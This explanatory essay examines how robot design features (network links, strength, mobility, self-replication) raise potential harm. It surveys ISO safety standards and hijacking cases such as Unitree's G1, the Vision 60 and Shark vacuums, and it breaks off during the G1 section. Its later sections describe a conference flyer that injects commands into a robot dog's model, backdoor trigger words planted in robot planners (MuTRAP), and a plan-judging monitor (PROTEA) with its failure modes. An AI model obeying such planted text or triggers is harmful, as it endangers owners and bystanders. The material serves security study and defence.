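# Robot design features that increase potential harm: network connections, physical reach and self-replication

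## How a machine's design changes the harm it can do

Robots and AI programs go wrong for many reasons, such as a worn cable, a careless owner or a criminal hacker. Whatever the reason, how many people get hurt, and how badly, depends a good deal on what the machine can do: how hard it can push, where it can go, who can send it commands, how long it can run without help, and whether it can copy itself. These capabilities result from design decisions, such as whether to fit a radio or a bigger motor.

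A robot is a machine with sensors, computing and motors that acts on the physical world with some independence. *Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2015) distinguishes robots from a laptop with a camera, which senses and processes but does not act on the world, and from a remote-control car with a camera, which senses and moves but leaves the processing to its operator. A robot does all three itself to some degree, and that degree varies widely. NASA staff steer the Mars rover from Earth, for example, but its software may still reject a command that would take it over a cliff.

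A software agent is an AI program that pursues tasks by taking actions through computers and networks, with or without a body. Calo describes a similar system, an imaginary room in which a projected figure uses sensors and speakers to talk to visitors and can order takeaway food on a line of credit. Calo writes that it would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that such a system acts on the world. As a working test, a system acts if it changes its surroundings directly, for example by deleting a file or opening a valve, rather than merely supplying information, such as an explanation of how valves work.

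ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard for machine designers, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and a risk as the probability of the harm combined with its severity. A swinging robot arm is a hazard for as long as it swings, but the risk may be tiny if nobody ever stands near it. The standard counts only injury or damage to health as harm, so a wrecked database would not qualify. That is too narrow for software agents, whose damage may be entirely to property or data, but the distinction between hazard and risk still applies.

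### Causes and features

The 2010 standard is based on the assumption that a hazard left without protective measures will sooner or later hurt someone. A designer who accepts this can work on the hazard without first guessing which failure will trigger it.

A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), makes the separation more explicit. It lists reasons why a machine may malfunction, including broken components, software errors, electromagnetic interference, damaged floors, "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI, and cybersecurity breaches. The draft adds that breaches introduce no new hazards, though they can start hazardous events. A robot arm has the same reach, speed and mass after it is hijacked, or when the AI controlling it is pursuing the wrong goal.

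ISO's members voted the draft down in late 2025, and a third version went out for comment in the summer of 2026, so the 2010 edition remains current for now. The objections seem to have been unrelated to the draft's point about breaches, which the third version keeps. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by IBF Solutions, a firm that sells compliance software, reports that the French labour ministry wanted clearer rules on guards for moving transmission parts and on the term "tolerable risk".

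Still, a machine's design features can't be completely separated from the causes of harm. The features set an upper limit on the harm, and the cause affects how close the machine gets to that limit. A random fault will seldom produce the most dangerous movement an arm can make, whereas an intruder may look for it. A network connection is a design feature that also adds a new way for things to go wrong.

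### Remove the hazard, then guard, then warn

Machine designers deal with hazards in a settled order of preference, which the ISO draft calls the three-step method. They start with inherently safe design, which means removing the hazard or reducing the risk through the machine's own characteristics. For example, they can limit a moving part's force, or limit its kinetic energy by limiting its mass and speed. They can also make a gap wide enough for a hand to fit through safely or too narrow for a hand to enter. Next, they reduce the remaining danger with safeguards such as fences, interlocks and sensors that stop the machine when someone comes near. Finally, they address the risks that still remain with warnings, instructions and training, which the draft forbids them to substitute for the earlier steps.

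The order is based on experience. ISO (2003) observes that measures built into the machine tend to keep working, while "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated" and people may not follow instructions. The 2010 edition kept the 2003 text without technical change.

In 1979, a parts-retrieval arm at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker who had climbed into the shelving to count parts. According to *Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018), the plant had no fence around the arm and no alarm. The arm also had no way to change its behaviour when a person was close. In 1981, a robot at a Kawasaki plant in Japan killed Kenji Urada by pinning him against another machine. Unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada had apparently jumped over it. An arm too weak to crush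 a person would not have killed either man, though it might also have been too weak for the job.

The standard allows for that last difficulty. Designers are to consider the machine's safety first, then its ability to do its work, then ease of use, then cost. The order of preference therefore does not require them to remove every dangerous feature, but if the machine can do its task without one, leaving it out is better than guarding it.

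The same reasoning applies to features that the 2003 standard was not written to cover, such as internet connections. If a household robot does not need the internet, leaving out the radio is inherently safe design. Encryption and a login are safeguards, and advice in the manual to choose a strong password is a warning. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, similarly requires warnings about the risks that remain despite safe design and safeguarding.

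### Four quantities

To compare features, it helps to break risk into four quantities. Likelihood is the chance that something goes wrong, number is how many machines are involved, severity is how much harm each machine does per hour, and duration is how many hours pass before somebody stops them. Multiplied together, they give a rough figure for expected harm:

expected harm per year = likelihood per year × number × severity × duration

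This comparison of a robot vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot uses invented numbers, with a bruise counting as 1 point of harm and a death as 1,000. A misbehaving vacuum trips and bruises someone once every ten hours, or 0.1 points an hour. A misbehaving humanoid causes 50 points of harm an hour, equivalent to a broken arm. Each runs for two hours before someone stops it. Each machine on its own has a 2% chance a year of a dangerous fault. In the connected case, the maker links 1,000 of them to one server, and there is a 4% chance a year of a breach that reaches them all.

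| Case | Likelihood | Number | Severity | Duration | Expected points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vacuum, own fault | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.004 |
| One humanoid, own fault | 0.02 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 vacuums, shared breach | 0.04 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 8 |
| 1,000 humanoids, shared breach | 0.04 | 1,000 | 50 | 2 | 4,000 |

The humanoid's body makes it 500 times worse than the vacuum in either setting. But a breach of the vacuum fleet is still four times worse than a fault in a single humanoid, which is easy to miss when considering only the machine's strength.

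The product also doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. A thousand humanoids with no connection would have about 20 separate faults a year, for an expected total of 2,000 points. Connected humanoids would still have those faults, and the risk of a breach would add 4,000 points, tripling the average to 6,000. The connection changes the timing of the harm far more than the average. In 24 years out of 25 there is no breach. In the other year all thousand machines misbehave together and do 100,000 points of harm, the equivalent of a hundred deaths in two hours. Hospitals can cope with 20 accidents spread over a year, but they may not cope with that much harm at once.

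The formula is an aid to comparison, not a measured law, because nobody has good values to put into it, least of all for likelihood. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues cite at least 33 deaths and injuries from industrial robots over 30 years in the United States, and more than 100 accidents every year in Germany. Counts that far apart must reflect different definitions, incomplete reporting, or both. The ISO draft states that in many applications risk can only be estimated qualitatively, and that designers should not take a clean accident record as proof of low risk.

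The four quantities also affect one another. Strength increases duration as well as severity, because a person can put an out-of-control robot vacuum in a cupboard but can't do that with a strong humanoid. A network connection may let an intruder in, but it may also let the maker stop every machine within minutes. Severity is rarely constant over time. If a robot does its worst harm in the first second, cutting the duration from two hours to ten minutes doesn't protect the people standing next to it from that harm.

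Multiplying the number of machines by the duration doesn't give the correct total of machine-hours when the number grows during the incident. Suppose the number of machines grows smoothly from one to sixteen over forty hours, doubling every ten hours. Multiplying the starting number by the duration gives 40 machine-hours, and using the final number gives 640. Adding up the machines present at each moment gives the true figure, about 216.

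With those cautions, each feature has a quantity that it mainly changes:

- Connections change likelihood, by giving outsiders a way in, and number, by letting one flaw reach many machines.
- Strength changes severity, since force, speed and mass decide what a single contact does to a body.
- Mobility changes severity too, through the people exposed: a machine that can leave the room can reach more of them.
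- Self-maintenance changes duration, because a machine that finds its own energy and repairs does not run down.
- Self-replication changes number, and goes on changing it as time passes.

The ISO draft differs in treating exposure (how many people enter the danger zone and for how long) as part of the probability of harm. Counting exposed people under severity works just as well, provided that nobody counts them twice.

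### Copyable data and physical harm

Calo's article gives the best-known account of why robots deserve separate treatment. Digital information spreads easily and at almost no cost ("promiscuous" is Calo's word), and for decades its failures mostly destroyed other information. American courts have refused compensation for data lost in a computer crash under the economic loss doctrine, and hardly anyone would think of suing because a word processor froze and lost a manuscript. The doctrine does not bar claims for physical injury. Robots, in Calo's view, combine "arguably for the first time" the free spread of data with the capacity to do physical harm. A bullet can also hurt people at a distance, but it isn't programmed. Two robots with identical bodies may behave quite differently because of a small difference in code, which may have been written in a large corporate laboratory or a teenager's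 bedroom.

The combination of copyable software and the ability to cause physical harm may not distinguish robots from other machines, because modern cars have both, whether or not they drive themselves. A car from 1970 could kill but had no software to copy, whereas a recent car has plenty. Calo's own examples include driver assistance. Some lane-keeping systems only alert the driver, while others push back through the steering wheel.

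A pacemaker senses the heart's rhythm, runs a program and delivers a pulse, and a bad program could kill the patient. Each device endangers only one person, because it has very little strength and goes only where its wearer goes. However, a flaw in the program may be present in every unit of that model.

The thermostat is a borderline case. An old one with a metal strip that bends as it warms has no code to copy. An internet thermostat runs code that can be copied, but it can hurt someone only through the heating and only slowly, for instance by leaving a frail person's house cold through a January night.

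Calo's claim that robots combine copyable data with physical effects for the first time looks weak, and he hedges it. A footnote grants that 3D printing and synthetic biology also combine them. Many kinds of devices do, though robots can rate high on every harm-increasing feature at once. The claim is still useful for understanding these devices because it shows what determines the number and severity of harms. Copied code carries its flaws into every machine that runs it, which increases the number of harms, while the machine's body largely determines how severe they are.

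Concern about these features developed piecemeal. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in an essay about machines that copy themselves. In 2009 a University of Washington team tested three household robots and described how a hacked one might injure its owner or damage the home. Jason Borenstein and Keith Miller wrote about the dangers of connecting robots to the internet in 2013, and Calo's article followed in 2015. By 2018 Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, who worked for a robot-security company and so had an interest in the conclusion, argued that the damage from a hacked PC is mostly virtual, unlike the damage from a hacked robot. They also drew a lasting distinction between safety, which protects the surroundings from the robot, and security, which protects the robot from its surroundings. Machine-safety engineers took up security late. The 2025 ISO draft added clauses on remote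 control, remote software updates and cybersecurity, and in the same year a paper from the research organisation RAND considered the features in combination.

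## External control: how outsiders can come to command a robot

External control is the command of a machine by someone or something outside it, whether authorised or not. Examples include an owner starting a robot vacuum cleaner from the office and a manufacturer's server installing new software on it overnight. A burglar steering the same vacuum would also be an example, probably using the same connection. The robot receives much the same signal in each case, so distinguishing the owner from the burglar requires a check that its designers built in.

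### Four channels

An internet connection can let outsiders control a robot from the greatest distance. Many household robots receive commands from an app on the owner's phone through the maker's server (the "cloud"). Anyone who obtains the account's login or finds a flaw in the server may be able to command the robot from another country. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target these logins, servers and update systems.

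To command a robot over short-range radio, such as Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, someone must be within range, often a few tens of metres. Infrared remote controls, which use light rather than radio, also work only from nearby. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot from Bluetooth range without a password. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two separate routes to full control, one of which starts over Bluetooth. Laflamme also exploited a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), so an attack can combine channels.

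To attack a robot through a physical port, such as a USB socket, an outsider must get to the machine or tamper with something that a trusted person will later plug into it. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, apparently got in on such a device.

Finally, outsiders can command a robot through its camera or microphone, without a radio or socket, if the robot runs an AI model that treats the words it picks up as instructions. Designers don't usually think of these sensors as control channels.

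### Borenstein and Miller's question

Jason Borenstein and Keith Miller asked in 2013 whether it was prudent to connect robots to the internet. They did not want to halt robotics, and their argument starts from the advantages of a connection. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A connection is useful. It allows remote control, and it lets robots share what they have learned. Software as complex as a robot's will have bugs, and online updates are one way to fix them.
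2. People have already exploited the internet for theft and sabotage of many kinds. If a robot can receive new orders from its owner or maker, an impostor may be able to send them too. A security robot might open the door to a burglar.
3. Robots are leaving the factory. An industrial arm often repeats one movement in one place, whereas the newer robots will work in changing surroundings, where their behaviour is harder to predict.
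4. Knowledgeable and conscientious owners can protect themselves with passwords and secure networks. But at least some early owners will probably be vulnerable, such as elderly people or children with disabilities.
5. Makers have reasons not to look too hard for trouble. It can delay a product, and a company that foresaw a harm may face more liability if the harm later happens.
6. Safety devices also fail. Here they follow Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in chemical and nuclear plants. In a tightly coupled system, small failures can interact in unexpected ways and defeat the safety devices, so Perrow recommends decoupling the parts.

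They therefore conclude that designers should ask, for each robot, whether an internet connection is "strictly necessary". If it is, designers should look for ways to limit how far any trouble can spread.

The argument shows only that a connection has a downside and so needs a justification. It doesn't show that a connection does more harm than good, since the first point might outweigh all the others for a given robot. Later evidence supports most of the argument, although asking only about the internet turns out to be too narrow.

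### Household robots in 2009

When Borenstein and Miller wrote, there was already evidence that impostors could gain access to robots. *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (Denning, Matuszek and colleagues, 2009) examined three robots then on sale for $250 to $350. The Rovio was a wheeled webcam for adults, and the Spykee was a toy "spy" robot that a parent could also drive from work. The RoboSapien V2 was a toy humanoid controlled by an infrared remote.

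Anyone who could reach the Rovio over the network could watch and listen through it without a password, even if the owner had set one. The team found no way to drive the Rovio or the Spykee without a valid login, but both robots exposed their logins to eavesdroppers in some situations. If the owner had allowed remote access, a stolen login worked from anywhere on the internet. The RoboSapien had no network connection, but it responded to any standard remote control in its line of sight.

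The owner might not have noticed an intruder. The Spykee chimed when somebody logged on, but the intruder could immediately turn down the volume.

None of these robots could do much physical damage. The Rovio and the Spykee could push light objects along the floor. The RoboSapien could pick up a set of keys and reach about 50 centimetres off the ground, but it failed to light a match, and its grip was too weak to open a door, so it could not have helped Borenstein and Miller's burglar. The team was more worried about spying, for instance on a child in her bedroom. Likelihood may well have been high in 2009, but severity was low because the robots were physically weak.

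The study also gives reason to doubt that careful owners can protect themselves. Denning and colleagues point out that a home has no trained administrator to look after its devices. But even an expert could not have protected the Rovio's video with a password, because the robot didn't check it.

### Three robots in 2026

By 2026 some consumer robots had motors that could hurt someone. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a robot lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk). They gave an AI security tool only each product's name. The tool looked for the robot's connections and tested them for weaknesses, while human operators guided it and stepped in when a test extended to a maker's servers.

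The team reports 38 flaws: 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. It rated 30 of them critical or high in severity. All three products had at least one point of entry that did not check who was connecting. The team attributes this to a lack of attention to security during development rather than to clever attacks.

The lawnmower reported its position every 30 seconds and stored a three-dimensional map of the owner's property. It had its own mobile-phone modem, so its data could bypass any protection on the home network. It also used the same server login as every other mower of its make, so the team could have sent commands to all 267 mowers connected at the time.

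Any Bluetooth device in range could connect to the exoskeleton and send it commands, including commands for motor control. The team also found a possible programming error that might reverse a motor setting, but did not confirm it with a test. They likewise found two of the 12 exoskeleton flaws only by reading the app's code.

The window cleaner accepted movement and water-spray commands from any device within Bluetooth range, which could be up to 70 metres according to the radio module's data sheet. The paper suggests that an outsider could switch off the suction while the robot was clinging to a window, but does not demonstrate this. A fall from an upper floor would endanger bystanders below.

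Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, a security firm that develops the AI tool, and their broader claim that the tool found in hours what would once have taken months of specialised research needs some caution. They also report that a separate, human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. It seems more likely that the flaws were easy to find with or without AI, which is worse news for owners because it means the barrier to an attack was already low.

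The window cleaner also shows why Borenstein and Miller's question, whether a robot strictly needs the internet, has to cover every communication channel. The robot has no internet connection of its own and reaches the maker's cloud only through the owner's phone. A designer could have decided that it didn't need the internet, left out the connection, and still sold a machine that strangers could command from the pavement. A window cleaner might need a radio link to a phone, but it hardly needs one that accepts any phone.

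### The Vision 60

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, on three high-severity flaws in the robot's controller app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. An altered copy of the app could join a live session without the operator noticing. An outsider on the local network could also cut the operator off and stop them from regaining control.

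NIST's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), the official US record of the lockout flaw, dates from 27 July 2026. More than four months later, press coverage of the advisory still mentioned no fix.

An outsider would have to get onto the robot's own network, which normally means being close to it, so these flaws expose one robot at a time. They are serious because an attack could be hard to end. In most accidents with a remotely operated machine, the operator ends the trouble by stopping the machine. Here the steering, cameras and remote stop all depend on the same local network, so an outsider who takes over the link presumably takes over the remote stop too. Perrow warned about this kind of tight coupling. A stop button on the robot's body, or a stop signal on a separate radio, would at least fail independently of that network, although somebody would have to walk up to the robot to use the button.

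The missing fix seems consistent with the suspicion that makers avoid looking for trouble, but other companies behaved differently. Unitree fixed its cloud service before Laflamme published. Laflamme, who earned $6,700 in bounties for the work, praised the company's security team for responding quickly. Unitree then released new robot software that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not verified this. The incentive problem that Borenstein and Miller describe is real, but bounties and publicity can counteract it.

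### Counting flaws

Individual cases can't show how common such flaws are. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of known weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. Its first analysis uses data up to 16 November, and Modern Robotics & A.I. give the main figures:

| Type of flaw | Records | Share |
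|---|---|---|
| All assessed: usable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| All assessed: requires touching the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robot-specific: usable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot-specific: has a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot-specific: could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

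The remaining 229 assessed flaws are presumably ones that an outsider can use only after getting some software onto the machine by other means. About half of the flaws in robots had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software.

These figures support the claim that most known weaknesses lie in robots' network connections rather than their physical sockets. They don't measure how often anyone attacks a robot. A flaw enters the database because a researcher looked for it, found it and published it, so a robot that is cheap and popular with researchers may have many recorded flaws while an obscure one has none. Calculating a rate of flaws would also require knowing how many robots of each kind are in use. Researchers have little reason to publish that someone with a screwdriver can tamper with a robot, which may partly explain why only eight records describe flaws that require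 touching the robot. A record without a confirmed fix may mean that no fix exists or only that nobody recorded one.

The group also has commercial ties to VicOne, a firm that sells security for cars and robots. VicOne helped build the database, and the people behind its research laboratory organise the community's Robotic Hacking Village. Given these ties, the judgement that 81 flaws could seriously affect safety deserves more caution than the other figures, though the counts aren't necessarily wrong.

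There is much less evidence of real attacks. In a 2018 demonstration, the security company IOActive infected two SoftBank robots, NAO and Pepper, with ransomware that stopped them working and disabled their factory reset (IOActive, 2026). In the lawnmower study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues noticed that at least one external client had downloaded about 725 megabytes from the maker's server over 49 days. This might have been an intruder or a contractor doing routine work. Any estimate of the likelihood of a hostile takeover is therefore a guess, and the likelihood is probably different for a military robot than for a lawnmower.

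### A robot with no network

A kitchen robot with no internet, Bluetooth or exposed sockets may still be open to external control. If it has a camera, a microphone and an onboard AI model that turns requests into movements, an outsider might be able to command it through speech or images.

Anyone who can influence a robot's task plan has some control over the robot. Usually, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns a person's request into this plan, and other software turns each step into motion (DeGeurin, 2026, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*). In the article's example, someone asks the robot to bring an apple to the cutting board and cut it. The plan is to find the apple, put it on the board, find the knife, pick it up and cut.

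Speech is the simplest way for an outsider to command a robot. A robot built to follow spoken requests will follow those of anyone it can hear, including a visitor, a child or a voice on a loudspeaker, unless it can tell voices apart.

Printed text can also let outsiders command a robot. In June 2026, *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, an article on the Taiwanese news site iThome, described a demonstration with a robot dog at a security conference in Taiwan. Researchers from VicOne had trained the dog's AI model to take up a fighting pose when shown a picture of a boxer and to make a heart shape with its front legs when shown a picture of a smiling woman. They then laid a conference flyer containing phrases about combat in front of the woman's picture. The dog's camera read the flyer, and the dog switched from the heart to a punch.

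VicOne's chief executive, Zheng Yili, concluded that switching off remote control does not make a robot safe, because nobody can control all the text it will see. Zheng gave the example of a newspaper advertisement. The demonstration only partly supports this conclusion. VicOne had trained the model itself, and a staged success with a model that knows a couple of gestures is little evidence of how often a flyer would work on a commercial robot. But it does show that such an attack is possible, and that the attacker needs no login and no equipment beyond a printer.

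An attacker can also plant a hidden instruction before the robot reaches its owner. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on a common method of adapting a general language model to a robot's job. The large model stays unchanged on a central server, while a small set of extra learned values, stored separately for each kind of robot, steers it towards a job such as kitchen work. The researchers took the role of an attacker who supplies the training data for those values or has access to the training itself, and made chosen words act as secret triggers.

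A robot with the tampered values behaves normally until a request contains a trigger word, and then its model produces a harmful plan chosen by the attacker. Seven language models, each tested with two triggers, produced the complete harmful plan for 97.3% to 100% of triggered requests. Without a trigger, they gave proper plans at least 99.4% of the time. Simulated household tasks also succeeded about as often after the tampering as before, so an owner testing the robot would have had no reason for suspicion. With 20 triggers in one model, even the least reliable worked 98.1% of the time.

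Those percentages measure written plans. The team also ran a physical demonstration using a robot arm on a wheeled base, a toy knife and a toy hand. When a request to serve an apple included a trigger word, the robot put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and moved it toward the hand.

Al Nahian and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of access, who can tamper with the model's training and later get the trigger into a request. The models they tested were also small, with at most eight billion parameters, and well behind the best models of late 2026. The demonstration robot was connected to a network, because its language model ran on a server. But the trigger works through the request itself, so moving the tampered model onto the robot and removing the radio would not obviously help. It might even make things worse, because the maker could no longer send a correction.

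Leaving out a network connection still keeps out nearly everyone, because few people are able to speak to the robot, show it something or tamper with its training. The designer of the kitchen robot has made external control much less likely and greatly reduced the number of machines one person can reach, but some risk remains. Flaw databases can't be used to measure that risk. Attacks on sensors have almost no entries in the standard flaw records, Zheng told iThome, and there is no system for tracking flaws in the models either.

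### Logins, permissions and checks on the plan

Authentication means checking who is sending a command before acting on it. It would have kept strangers off the Vision 60's administration page and stopped passers-by from driving the window cleaner. Software updates need the same check. The window cleaner accepted new software data without checking for a digital signature, which would have shown whether the data came from the maker. These measures are old and fairly cheap, and it's hard to think of a good reason to sell a robot with motors and no login. They wouldn't protect against the flyer, though, because words in a camera image have no sender to check.

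Requiring a login is not enough if each account can access too much. Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking that the customer owned that robot. Narrow permissions limit each person, account or device to the access it needs. Machines' own credentials need such limits too. Until a repair in July 2026, the genuine credentials from one Shark vacuum cleaner could be used to command others.

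Designers can also narrow permissions inside the robot. A fruit-slicing robot could have a fixed rule that it cuts only items on a list of foods, whatever commands its language model generates. Researchers have written such rules in formal logic. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) object in *PROTEA* that the rules take careful work and detailed knowledge of the setting, and usually don't carry over to a new one. This is a strong objection for a robot meant to do any household chore, but it has little force for a fruit slicer.

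PROTEA, an alternative from the same Binghamton group, has a second language model judge the plan before the robot carries it out. Judging a plan can be difficult because each step may look harmless on its own. In one example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, later moves the cup to a table, and later still serves coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between. PROTEA first strips the description of the room down to the objects in the plan. The judge then looks at one action at a time, together with the actions so far and the current state of those objects. If it finds the action acceptable, the system updates its description of the room and goes on to the next action; otherwise, the robot halts.

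To test PROTEA, the team inserted harmful behaviour, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on, into 750 harmless household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Six language models served as judges, and each was tested with PROTEA and with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

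The simpler method failed badly with some models. Phi-4 and Mixtral, for example, caught only about half of the harmful plans, and PROTEA improved their recall substantially. With the three models that were already good at the job, it mostly made things worse:

| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
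| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With Grok-3-mini, false alarms rose from about 7% to 31%. Seeing one step at a time made these judges too quick to raise alarms. They flagged the robot for approaching a rubbish bin before it had thrown anything away, and they classed discarding clean towels as malicious rather than wasteful. Altaweel and colleagues recommend choosing the method to suit the model. Current models are far more capable than the six tested and may well do better, but the tests don't cover them.

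False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real kitchen, where nearly every plan is harmless. For illustration, suppose a judge stops 95% of harmful plans and 5% of harmless ones, and one plan in 1,000 is harmful. Over 10,000 plans, it would stop 9 or 10 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so many owners would soon switch it off.

PROTEA also depends on an accurate description of the room and on a judge model that nobody has tampered with. A flyer that misleads the robot's camera could corrupt both the description and the plan, and the judge would add little protection if the robot's maker bought it from the same careless supplier as the planner. The researchers inserted the harmful content into the test plans themselves rather than using a planner with a hidden trigger, so it is unknown how well PROTEA would catch the Binghamton group's own attack. Checking only plans that involve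 blades, heat, chemicals or people would make the false alarms easier to tolerate, but it would miss a plan to throw the owner's keys in the bin, which is the kind of harm the judges detected least reliably.

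## Shared networks: one flaw in many robots

Robots from the same maker usually run the same software and depend on the same servers, so a problem that affects one may affect them all at the same time. This is called correlated failure, in which many machines fail at once from a shared cause, such as an attack, a faulty update or a server that stops responding.

Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1% chance per year of falling under an outsider's control. If the takeovers are independent, because each robot has its own weaknesses and an intruder has to start afresh each time, about 10 happen in a typical year. Some years will have 5 and others 15, but the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. The chance that all 1,000 are taken over in the same year is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

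Now suppose that the 1,000 robots can be taken over only through a single flaw they all share. Each year there is a 1% chance that somebody finds the flaw and takes over every robot. Otherwise, nobody takes over any. Each robot's risk is still 1% a year, and the average is still 10 robots a year, since 1% of 1,000 is 10.

| | Average takeovers per year | Chance of a year with none | Chance of all 1,000 in one year |
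|---|---|---|---|
| Independent takeovers | 10 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| One shared flaw | 10 | 99% | 1% |

The difference between the rows doesn't matter to a household with one robot, but it does to the local hospital. It also affects what the maker can learn. After ten years of independent takeovers, the maker has about 100 cases to study. With the shared flaw, there is a 90% chance that it sees no takeovers in ten years, which would look like proof of good security even though the flaw is still there.

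Real fleets fall somewhere between the two rows, and a shared flaw doesn't always cause failures at the same time. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled its whole fleet after several cars had driven past closed ramps into roadworks. All the cars were recalled, but they would meet closed ramps on different days. A correlated failure requires a common trigger as well as a common flaw. A network can supply the trigger, because a single command, update or loss of connection can affect every machine within minutes.

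### Perrow's tightly coupled systems

Borenstein and Miller took their advice about decoupling from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argues that two properties together make a system prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators may not see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that the system has no slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene.

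An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, so the cause of a breakdown is usually plain. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom shuts down another. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. The book's main case is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent. Every backup device adds another part that can interact with the rest, whereas decoupling lets operators isolate a failed part and gives them time to think.

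This advice applies to robots better than the theory behind it does. Heat and pressure link the parts of a power station, and its fuel keeps producing heat after the operators shut it down. Two vacuum cleaners in different homes have no physical link, and most can simply stop. The flaws that expose whole fleets also tend to be simple, such as a missing check on a server. Perrow distinguishes component failures from "system accidents", in which failures interact in a way the designers did not foresee, and a missing check is a component failure. But the maker's server still couples the vacuums tightly, and a barrier between them would limit the damage whether the flaw was simple or complex.

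In the year 2000 problem, many computers shared a flaw: they stored years as two digits and might misread the new century. Everyone knew the date in advance, and little went wrong on the day. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents*, a review of Perrow's book, offers two explanations, that people had taken the warnings seriously or that the danger was "wildly hyped". If an attacker exploited a flaw shared by many robots, their operators would not know the date in advance.

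### The Shark vacuums

Each connected Shark vacuum cleaner uses a digital certificate, a kind of electronic pass, to log in to the maker's cloud service on Amazon's servers. In 2026 a researcher who publishes as tokay0 found that these certificates gave far too much access. Someone with one vacuum's certificate could send commands to other vacuums and, on some models, watch through the camera and obtain the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

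tokay0 demonstrated this only on vacuums bought for the purpose, taking control of one with another's certificate. The much larger numbers in the press came from watching traffic in one of Amazon's server regions for 24 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* gives the count as 1,517,605 serial numbers, of which 673,816, or 44%, gave a reply linked to the command feature. According to Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), tokay0 took the reply as a sign that a vacuum had that feature.

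Nobody showed that 674,000 vacuums had been hacked, or that each would have accepted commands. A great many probably would have, since they used the same service. The count covered only one region, so the number of exposed vacuums worldwide may have been higher. However, each certificate worked only in its own region, so one stolen certificate could not have given access to vacuums everywhere. This regional limit seems to have been the only barrier inside the fleet.

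The maker, SharkNinja, took 20 weeks to fix the flaw. tokay0 reported it on 1 March and made it public in July, after the company had missed its own target date. SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July by changing the cloud service, which protected every vacuum at once, so owners had nothing to install. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

Other makers have made similar mistakes. In February 2026, the servers of the drone maker DJI treated one customer, Sammy Azdoufal, as the owner of nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries, Fortune (2026) reports. The security researcher Andreas Makris found the same administrator password on thousands of Yarbo robot lawnmowers and mapped more than 11,000 of them. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers* adds that a hacker could in theory start the blades remotely. Nobody seems to have tried this, but such a flaw could do much more harm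 in a fleet of mowers than in one of vacuums.

### The Unitree G1

The Shark flaw worked through a central server. Olivier Laflamme's attack on Unitree's G1 humanoid could also pass from one robot to another, because a hijacked robot could use its Bluetooth radio to attack the next G1 in range. Security researchers call such an attack "wormable". *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), from the industry newsletter Novel Bits, describes it as spreading from robot to robot "and so on indefinitely".

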